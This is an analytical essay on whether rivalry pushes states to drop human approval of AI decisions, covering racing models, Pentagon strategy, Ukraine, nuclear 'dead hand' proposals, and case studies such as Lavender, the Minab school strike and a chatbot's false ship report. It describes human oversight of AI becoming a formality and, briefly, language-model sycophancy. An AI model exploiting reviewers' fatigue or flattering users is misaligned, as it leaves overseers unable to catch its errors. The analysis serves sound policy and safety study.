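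Rivals also meet more than once, which can give them a reason to keep human approval even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state keeps approval until the other drops it, then drops it permanently. A state that drops approval first gains one point now and loses one in every later round, so it has no reason to do so if it values a point in the next round at least half as much as a point today. But this works only if each state can tell when the other has dropped approval. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight, which also makes treaties harder to negotiate.

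### How to tell which game it is

Whether a state removes its approval step depends on whether automating alone is better for it than both sides keeping approval, and whether, once a rival has automated, following is better than holding out. If accidents were so bad that mutual automation was worth less than 1, a state would keep its approval step whatever its rival did.

Military exercises could provide some evidence on both. Planners could set an automated force against one that needs human approval and count friendly-fire losses, civilian deaths and unwanted escalations as well as victories. Records of real failures would also help. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

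Whether a state automates attack or defence also affects how its rivals respond. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1970s that states have less reason to attack when technology favours the defender, an idea that Lohn applies to cyber conflict. An automatic gun that only shoots down incoming missiles does little harm to a neighbour that fires none, so the neighbour has little reason to automate in reply. Automated bombers would give it more reason to do so. However, Lohn doubts that it is useful to look for a single overall balance between offence and defence, even in cyber conflict. The same system can also often serve both purposes.

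Governments' behaviour can also help show which game they are in. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state drops human approval even when it is sure its rival will keep it, whereas in the stag hunt a state keeps approval if it is sure its rival will too. A state that automates in areas where it believes no rival has is probably not acting out of fear of being left behind. Officials' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because in either game they can use "the other side is doing it" to argue for a larger budget.

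### A model of racing and caution

In the two games a state either keeps its precautions or drops them, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats caution as a matter of degree. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. When μ is large, capability matters more than skipping precautions.

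The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s·e. Against this, the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

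s = μ/(e·n),

or total safety if that figure is above 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 2, both take full precautions. With five such rivals, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The surprising result concerns information. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
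|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At this level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking fewer precautions than the leader. The leader therefore takes almost no precautions when the race is very close.

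The last row of the table is an exception, because when enmity is low and skill matters little, publishing everything is safer than letting each team know only its own strength. A runner-up that does not much mind losing gives up sooner, so a leader that knows it is modestly ahead can be careful. Total ignorance is still the safest condition in every row, but states can hardly choose it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the model also applies to other technological races where being first brings a large advantage, and an approval step is the kind of precaution they describe. The information in the model is about capability, however, so their result isn't a general argument against openness between rivals. A government may cut its reviews if it learns that its enemy's drones are nearly as good as its own. But learning that the enemy still requires an officer to approve each strike may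 make it feel able to keep them, as in the stag hunt.

The model is also limited to one race with one winner, in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real armies compete for years, and the losing side's automated weapons could start a war as easily as the winning side's.

### The Pentagon's strategy and its new command

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, adopted the racing argument as policy in an AI strategy dated 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The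 kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Hegseth backed this with deadlines and incentives. He wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He ordered monthly reports on how fast the priority projects deploy AI, and told officials to review the funding of exercises that do not use it meaningfully. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Under the delegation test, the department will learn a lot about time saved. The strategy also calls for measures of use, mission impact and model objectivity, but it does not specifically call for tracking how often the systems are wrong or how many of their errors people catch.

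None of this abolishes human approval for the use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the new board might be able to waive parts of it. Hegseth's memo does not name the directive as a barrier.

The memo also claims that the United States is ahead of its adversaries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a large lead takes full precautions, so Hegseth's readiness to accept imperfect alignment is a little odd. It would make sense if he thinks the lead is small or easily lost, or if he believes the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by dropping precautions even if its rival keeps them.

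On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He was referring mainly to procurement. He wants engineers and companies to work directly with frontline units, and cited Ukraine as proof that weapons must adapt quickly. The command is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption, but much weaker evidence that it removes approval, because an army can buy drones faster and still require a person to approve each strike. However, each operator can supervise only so many drones, so a force that buys very large numbers of them will find it harder to keep approving strikes individually.

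The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a 30 November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and a deadline of 7 January for proposing a commander. Under the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not legislate.

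Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command under existing law but may need legislation for the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. Support in Congress looked doubtful in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

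Congress has also pushed to keep humans in control. The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control. It would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of this text came from two Democratic senators, and the Republican majority accepted it. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and includes its own version of an autonomous systems command. The committee seems to have judged that rivalry justifies automating much of the battlefield but not the launch of nuclear weapons. Its bill would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though another bill would.

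### Ukraine

Ukraine is a better test than any strategy document, because delay gets its soldiers killed. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes two main pressures on its army, danger and a shortage of soldiers. Since 2024 an elite Russian unit, Rubicon, has hunted drone operators behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in one week. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million men were evading mobilisation. Frontline units are at 50–60% of their intended strength. Jamming can also cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, which is another reason to let drones do more by themselves.

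Fedorov wants to move operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Only full autonomy would remove human approval, since an operator 500 kilometres away is safer and can still approve every strike as long as the link works. In late 2025, Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. Ukraine could save those soldiers' lives without giving up human decisions, and the speed of the decisions was not the main problem.

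Jamming is harder to deal with, because a pilot cannot approve anything once the link is lost. Ukraine's usual, partial solution is to have a pilot choose the target and let software steer the drone for the last stretch of the flight. The pilot still approves the strike, but earlier, and can no longer call it off if a civilian car appears. The article reports that full autonomy remains rare, and that most systems use AI for navigation and final guidance while people choose the target. *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, cites a report by the American public broadcaster NPR that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine.

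In air defence, Ukraine no longer requires a person to approve each interception. Its Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones on its own. In a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than it prevented, and if an interceptor hits the wrong object, that object will usually be a drone. The case resembles the ship's gun in the section on delay. Whether Russia keeps a human in the loop matters little here, since the interceptor would be worth having even if a Russian pilot approved every attack.

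The human role in offensive targeting is less settled. The Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People still check the targets and decide which to strike, but the article raises the question of when human control exists in name only. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that in September 2026 witnesses before Congress raised a similar doubt about American AI targeting.

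On the whole, the war in Ukraine supports the claim that war pushes armies towards autonomy. It gives less support to the simple explanation that each side automates because the other has. Casualties and a shortage of soldiers would push Ukraine towards autonomy even if Russia automated nothing. Russia has more soldiers and so needs autonomy less, but it may have to automate too if Ukraine's systems succeed.

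### Perimeter and the American "dead hand"

Nuclear planners faced the same question in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union deployed a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Soviet leaders would activate it only if they feared losing the ability to command their forces. After that, according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, it became "ultrafast and automated" and would launch what was left of the arsenal. Hoffman also describes duty officers in a deep bunker who would take the final step, so the popular belief that the system could launch without humans is probably wrong.

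There is a serious argument that such a system makes war less likely. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait to see whether a warning is false, so delegating the decision to retaliate reduces the pressure to launch on a warning. This matters because early-warning systems do raise false alarms, as Petrov's did in 1983. But a fault in the retaliation system could start a war after everyone who might have corrected it was dead or out of reach.

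Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider going further. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving less time to decide how to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might strike six minutes after launch. Under their proposal, a president could decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and an AI system would then detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. Unlike Perimeter, it would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

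Under this plan the president formally controls the list of responses, but the system has the real authority during an attack because it determines which attack is happening. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button, which seems a fair summary.

Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They gave three alternatives:

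- Build forces that can survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways.
- Strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent.
- Place missiles near the adversary's borders so that it has as little time as America does, in the hope of forcing arms talks.

They admitted that every option was risky, and that an AI cannot learn nuclear war by repetition as it learns the board game Go. The third alternative illustrates how rivalry removes approval steps, since an adversary with six minutes to decide would have the same reason to automate.

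O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the threat was exaggerated. The Russian Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower on a long flight, so the president would have more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can hit ports but cannot reach Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the headquarters of the command responsible for American nuclear forces. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. According to O'Brien, Russia built these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. He says much less about the six-minute cruise missile, the hardest threat for his argument to dismiss, though Lowther and McGiffin wrote that such missiles were still in development.

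O'Brien's other objection applies regardless of flight times. In a crisis, an adversary will feed false data to sensors and then attack the sensors and the networks behind them. A Go program always has the exact position of the stones, while a launch system would have to decide whether a lost signal meant a broken cable or a destroyed city. Designers could make it ignore doubtful signals, but then it might miss the surprise attack it was meant to answer.

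He does want AI to help analysts. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. To protect the president's ability to decide, he suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, and pre-delegation to people rather than AI, through sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if the government is destroyed.

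The United States did not copy Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin write that the Soviet Union was the only country to pursue automated command of nuclear weapons, and that American leaders were reluctant to hand launch decisions to machines. In both of the games above, a state whose rival has dropped approval does best to drop it too, but the United States kept it for more than three decades. It had submarines that could survive an attack, so it lost little by keeping approval, and a false launch would have been catastrophic. With those payoffs, a state keeps approval whatever its rival does.

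### What states believe about each other's machines

A government that fears its rival's automation usually has reasons to fear its own. A system that fires on the wrong aircraft harms its own country first, and generals don't want weapons they can't call back. Security experts in both China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). If officials on both sides share this fear of their own systems, the situation is closer to the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma, and evidence that the rival is holding back could be very valuable.

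Such evidence is scarce. Lowther and McGiffin relied on an interview with a former commander of Russia's missile forces for the claim that Perimeter still works and has been improved. He may well be right, but a nuclear power has an obvious interest in making its enemies believe such a claim. Companies that sell autonomous weapons have reasons to exaggerate what their products do alone, and governments that worry about the laws of war have reasons to stress human control. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 shows that AI itself can cause the mistaken belief.

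O'Brien compares Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning to that of Team B, a panel of outside experts who reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power in 1976. The panel credited the Soviet Union with several capabilities it turned out not to have. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it took this as a sign that the system might be secret. An analyst who reasons this way about a rival's approval steps could put p above two-thirds whatever the rival did.

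## How human approval becomes a formality

The conditions that make an approval step useful often disappear one at a time, even though governments seldom remove the step itself from the rules. Each of these changes saves time, and none looks like a decision to hand power to a machine.

### From a real check to a signature

In a hypothetical benefits office, an AI system looks for fraudulent claims, and a caseworker must approve each recommendation to stop a payment. At first the system makes 16 recommendations a day. The caseworker spends half an hour on each file, sometimes phones the claimant, and rejects a few of the recommendations.

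Even at this stage the system selects what she sees. It ranks the claims, so she never looks at the ones it passed over, and it summarises the files, so she may miss a letter on page 40 that explains the claim. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes the same problem in military targeting as a "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

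Then the volume rises. Software that can write 16 recommendations a day can write 1,000 at little extra cost, but people need far more time to read them:

| Time spent on each item | Person-hours a day for 1,000 items | Reviewers needed, at 8 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |

The office would need 63 caseworkers instead of one to keep the half-hour review. With five, each file would get 2.4 minutes, or 1.2 if the volume then doubled. Caseworkers would stop reading the files without being told to, because they wouldn't have time.

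Reviewers in a hurry also stop asking the harder questions. Under British targeting doctrine, according to the War on the Rocks article, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also in secret ceasefire talks. A reviewer can confirm in 20 seconds that the man is on the target list, but working out how his death would affect the talks takes much longer.

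Refusing a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. Suppose the caseworker can accept one in 20 seconds, but refusing takes another 15 minutes because she must write down her reasons. If she handles 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has time to refuse nine. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, it makes 50 errors, and she could stop only 18% of them even if she spotted every one. She may also have a personal reason to accept. If she pays a claim that the system flagged and it turns out to be fraudulent, the mistake is hers, but if she follows the system and wrongly stops a payment, she can point to its advice.

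An official who reviews an AI system's decisions may eventually stop looking for errors. Even people who are looking often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate AI system makes fewer errors, so its reviewers probably become more likely to miss the ones that remain.

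*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline among people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. As agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give. This finding is informed opinion, based on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and does not measure how fast the decline happens.

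An office in this position could still be doing more good than before. If the system is accurate, 1,000 quick checks might stop more fraud than 16 careful ones. But the managers are likely to misjudge how many errors the approval step catches. They may remember that caseworkers used to catch half of them, and use that figure to justify giving the system more cases long after the share has fallen to a few per cent.

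### Automation bias in experiments

Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring the flight than participants without one, even though they could also see instruments that were always right.

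The main experiment on national security is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, saw advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change it. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent the adviser was said to be and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

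Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officials, a short introductory course could make them more deferential to AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Trained air-defence crews might do better, or they might do worse after months with a system that was nearly always right.

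A 2025 medical trial tested people with much more expertise. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to assess its output critically. Half received correct advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%.

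The trial was small and did not compare either group with doctors who had no AI. It does show that expertise and a warning do not fully protect people from bad advice. The doctors also had an easier job than most officials in one respect, because half of the cases in the second group contained an error. Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that the doctors would have missed a larger share of the errors if errors had been rare.

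### How often people say yes to AI agents

Software developers who use AI agents now get approval requests all day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, asks for permission before it runs many commands or edits files. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company called this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and used the figure to argue for letting software make more of these decisions.

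A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. If 50 out of 1,000 requests would do damage, users who approve 930 might have refused all 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, or they might have refused 70 harmless requests and approved every harmful one. To tell these cases apart, an employer or a ministry would have to know how often people approve requests they should refuse.

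Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, rather than giving up oversight. However, a developer can usually undo a bad edit and see within minutes whether the program works, while an official who approves a deportation or an air strike can do neither.

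### Officials who keep the signature and lose the decision

Senior reviewers face the same problem as caseworkers. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses the history of imperial China to explain how rulers can keep the right to decide while the people who prepare their papers in effect make the decisions. It separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information a decision depends on. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority, but Niu pays more attention to paperwork. An emperor could not see all of his huge territory himself or read every report from it, so whoever controlled access to him, the order of his papers and the drafting of his edicts could govern without disobeying him.

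In one of Niu's examples, the Tang emperors needed to send military orders quickly to distant commanders after the An Lushan rebellion of the eighth century. The regular bureaucracy was thorough but slow, so they gave the job to eunuchs of the inner court. The eunuchs began as messengers, but over time they gained the power to put some reports first and delay others, and so to determine which problems the emperor treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. Niu calls this "routing capture" and compares the eunuchs to the software that retrieves and ranks documents for an official today.

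Officials may also approve an AI system's recommendations because they fear the consequences of disagreeing. In the third century BC, the Qin chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some courtiers agreed with him and some kept silent. He later had those who said it was a deer prosecuted, and after that nobody at court dared to contradict him. The penalty in a modern office is milder, but an official who keeps questioning the system's recommendations may get a reputation for being obstructive.

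Niu also compares the deer with sycophancy in language models, their tendency to agree with what a user already believes. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and people often give higher ratings to answers they like. This analogy seems looser, because Zhao Gao frightened other people into lying, whereas a sycophantic model says what the user's own ratings have trained it to say. Both the emperor and the user end up badly informed, but the user is partly responsible.

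Like Aghion and Tirole, Niu thinks that sensible people let their approval become a formality, because approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it. He suggests looking for three symptoms: the evidence behind decisions becomes harder to trace, officials see fewer options when they make a choice, and people who object have fewer ways to be heard. An auditor could look for all three in an agency's records without knowing what the officials were thinking.

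Niu also argues that capable, digitised administrations absorb AI errors internally, so the public hears about fewer of them. In his comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, higher state capacity and digitalisation were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of each country's AI sector. But better-run states may simply have fewer failures. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and does not claim to measure how safe the systems are, so the result is consistent with his argument but only weak evidence for it.

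### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a rule requiring a human reviewer might do harm if reviewers often fail. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require that human involvement be "meaningful".

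Green cites research suggesting that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They do not reliably tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and explanations of how the algorithm works do not reliably help. He also argues that requiring human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm it could not otherwise defend, because the agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who reviews the output. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official, who had the least influence over the process.

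The minister can truthfully assure parliament that a caseworker in the benefits office approves every stopped payment. That may persuade parliament to allow a system it would have rejected if the minister had described it as automatic. Without the approval rule, someone might have asked about the 5% error rate.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before they rely on it. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone. His argument is persuasive against rules that merely require a person to be present, but weaker against rules that also give that person enough time and protect them when they refuse. Many of the experiments he draws on tested people with little experience of the task and little information beyond the algorithm's output.

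### Lavender

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality in war concerns Israel's bombing of Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender": The AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli outlet. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and been directly involved in using AI for targeting. They said a system called Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's first weeks. The army approved wide use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct.

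One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. By the officers' account, the check was mainly meant to confirm that the target was a man, because the militant organisations had no women in their military wings. The officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or the reasons for the system's choice.

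In a statement published by The Guardian, the army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Neither side disputes that software helped to compile information about suspected militants, or that a person was supposed to check each target before a strike. They disagree about what the software's output amounted to and how thorough the check was. They may disagree partly because the army was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. The number of seconds spent on each target, the error rate and the count of 37,000 all come from unnamed witnesses, and outsiders cannot confirm them without the army's logs.

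If the officers' account is right, the check could hardly have worked. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or about five working weeks for one person. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, which is more than nine years of full-time work. A 10% error rate across the whole list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Abraham's sources mentioned men who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and a reviewer who only confirmed that the target was male would approve all of them.

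### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, whose report has not been released. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

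The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. Reuters found that the school also had its own website, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

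The officials described how the school could have become a target anyway. The main military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes by 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to that database. The outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. Its recommended targets for the first day included the school.

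Time was short because the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Officials told Bloomberg that the AI system Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

A different figure has become popular but is less reliable. The War on the Rocks article divides 24 hours by 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This assumes that one person made all the decisions in a row on the day of the strikes, but many people worked in parallel, and they had drawn up lists of targets before the war began. The calculation gives a sense of the pace, but not of how long anybody looked at the school.

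Several kinds of specialist normally examine a target before a strike, including intelligence and imagery analysts, lawyers and commanders. If six reviewers each caught 30% of errors independently, together they would catch 88%. But if all six rely on the same outdated database entry, they will tend to make the same mistake, and together may catch little more than one of them would. In Minab, according to the officials, some people at US Central Command, which ran the operation, also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound, they made an error of omission.

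Nobody from the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm reviewed the school, though their checks might have used other information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a new campaign.

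How much AI contributed remains in dispute. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame because they had maintained the outdated data. Military Times reported that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance, but that does not show that Claude ranked this target or that the ranking affected the strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no reporting so far shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

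Outdated data is therefore the likely cause, and it could have led to the same strike without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials misidentified the building and failed to catch the mistake when they checked their databases. The stronger criticism of Maven is that it let the military process many more targets in the same time while the military was losing the staff who might have questioned one of them. Admiral Cooper's statement and this criticism can both be true, since a commander may have final authority over a target and no reason to suspect that it is a school.

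The planners could probably have waited for a proper check. They wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond, so postponing the whole attack might have seriously weakened it. But a building does not move, and leaving one unverified site off the first day's list would have made very little difference by comparison.

United Nations investigators concluded in September 2026 that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, and that this was worse than negligence. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

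The same month, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice warned of "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". According to Oliverio, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. When an officer approves a target by clicking a button, the click shows that someone clicked, but not what that person had seen, how long they took, or what would have happened to them if they had refused.

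### The Chinese ship

Two days after the hearing, CNN disclosed that an AI system's mistake had led to a false report about a Chinese ship. According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynet's summary of CNN's reporting, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme.

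The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated the report. This may have been the more damaging step. Officers cannot recheck every report, so they judge quality by signs such as format, source and tone. These signs were useful when a proper report took an experienced analyst some effort to produce. AI can now make a guess look like a carefully checked assessment, so the officers who approved the preparations had less reason to question the report.

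Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their information came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources. An analyst working without AI could also have misread the manifest, but a colleague could have asked him how he knew. The analyst who relied on AI may not have been able to answer that question.

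All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command that supplied the original intelligence responded to CNN. CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. One source claimed that the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted.

Officials familiar with the government's AI systems told CNN that there is no single standard for checking the systems' output, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Another source complained of having "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials days after the disclosure, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead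 of governing it.

### When reviewers do catch errors

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after they looked more closely at the report. They had time to look, they had access to the information behind the report, and someone had the authority to stop an operation already under way. Petrov had some of the same advantages in 1983.

Better evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, and nobody told the workers. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare how the workers treated right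 and wrong ones.

The workers were less likely to follow the algorithm when its score was wrong, even where overriding it took the extra effort of getting a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had heard the caller's allegation and could consult the family's records, so they had reason to doubt a score that did not fit.

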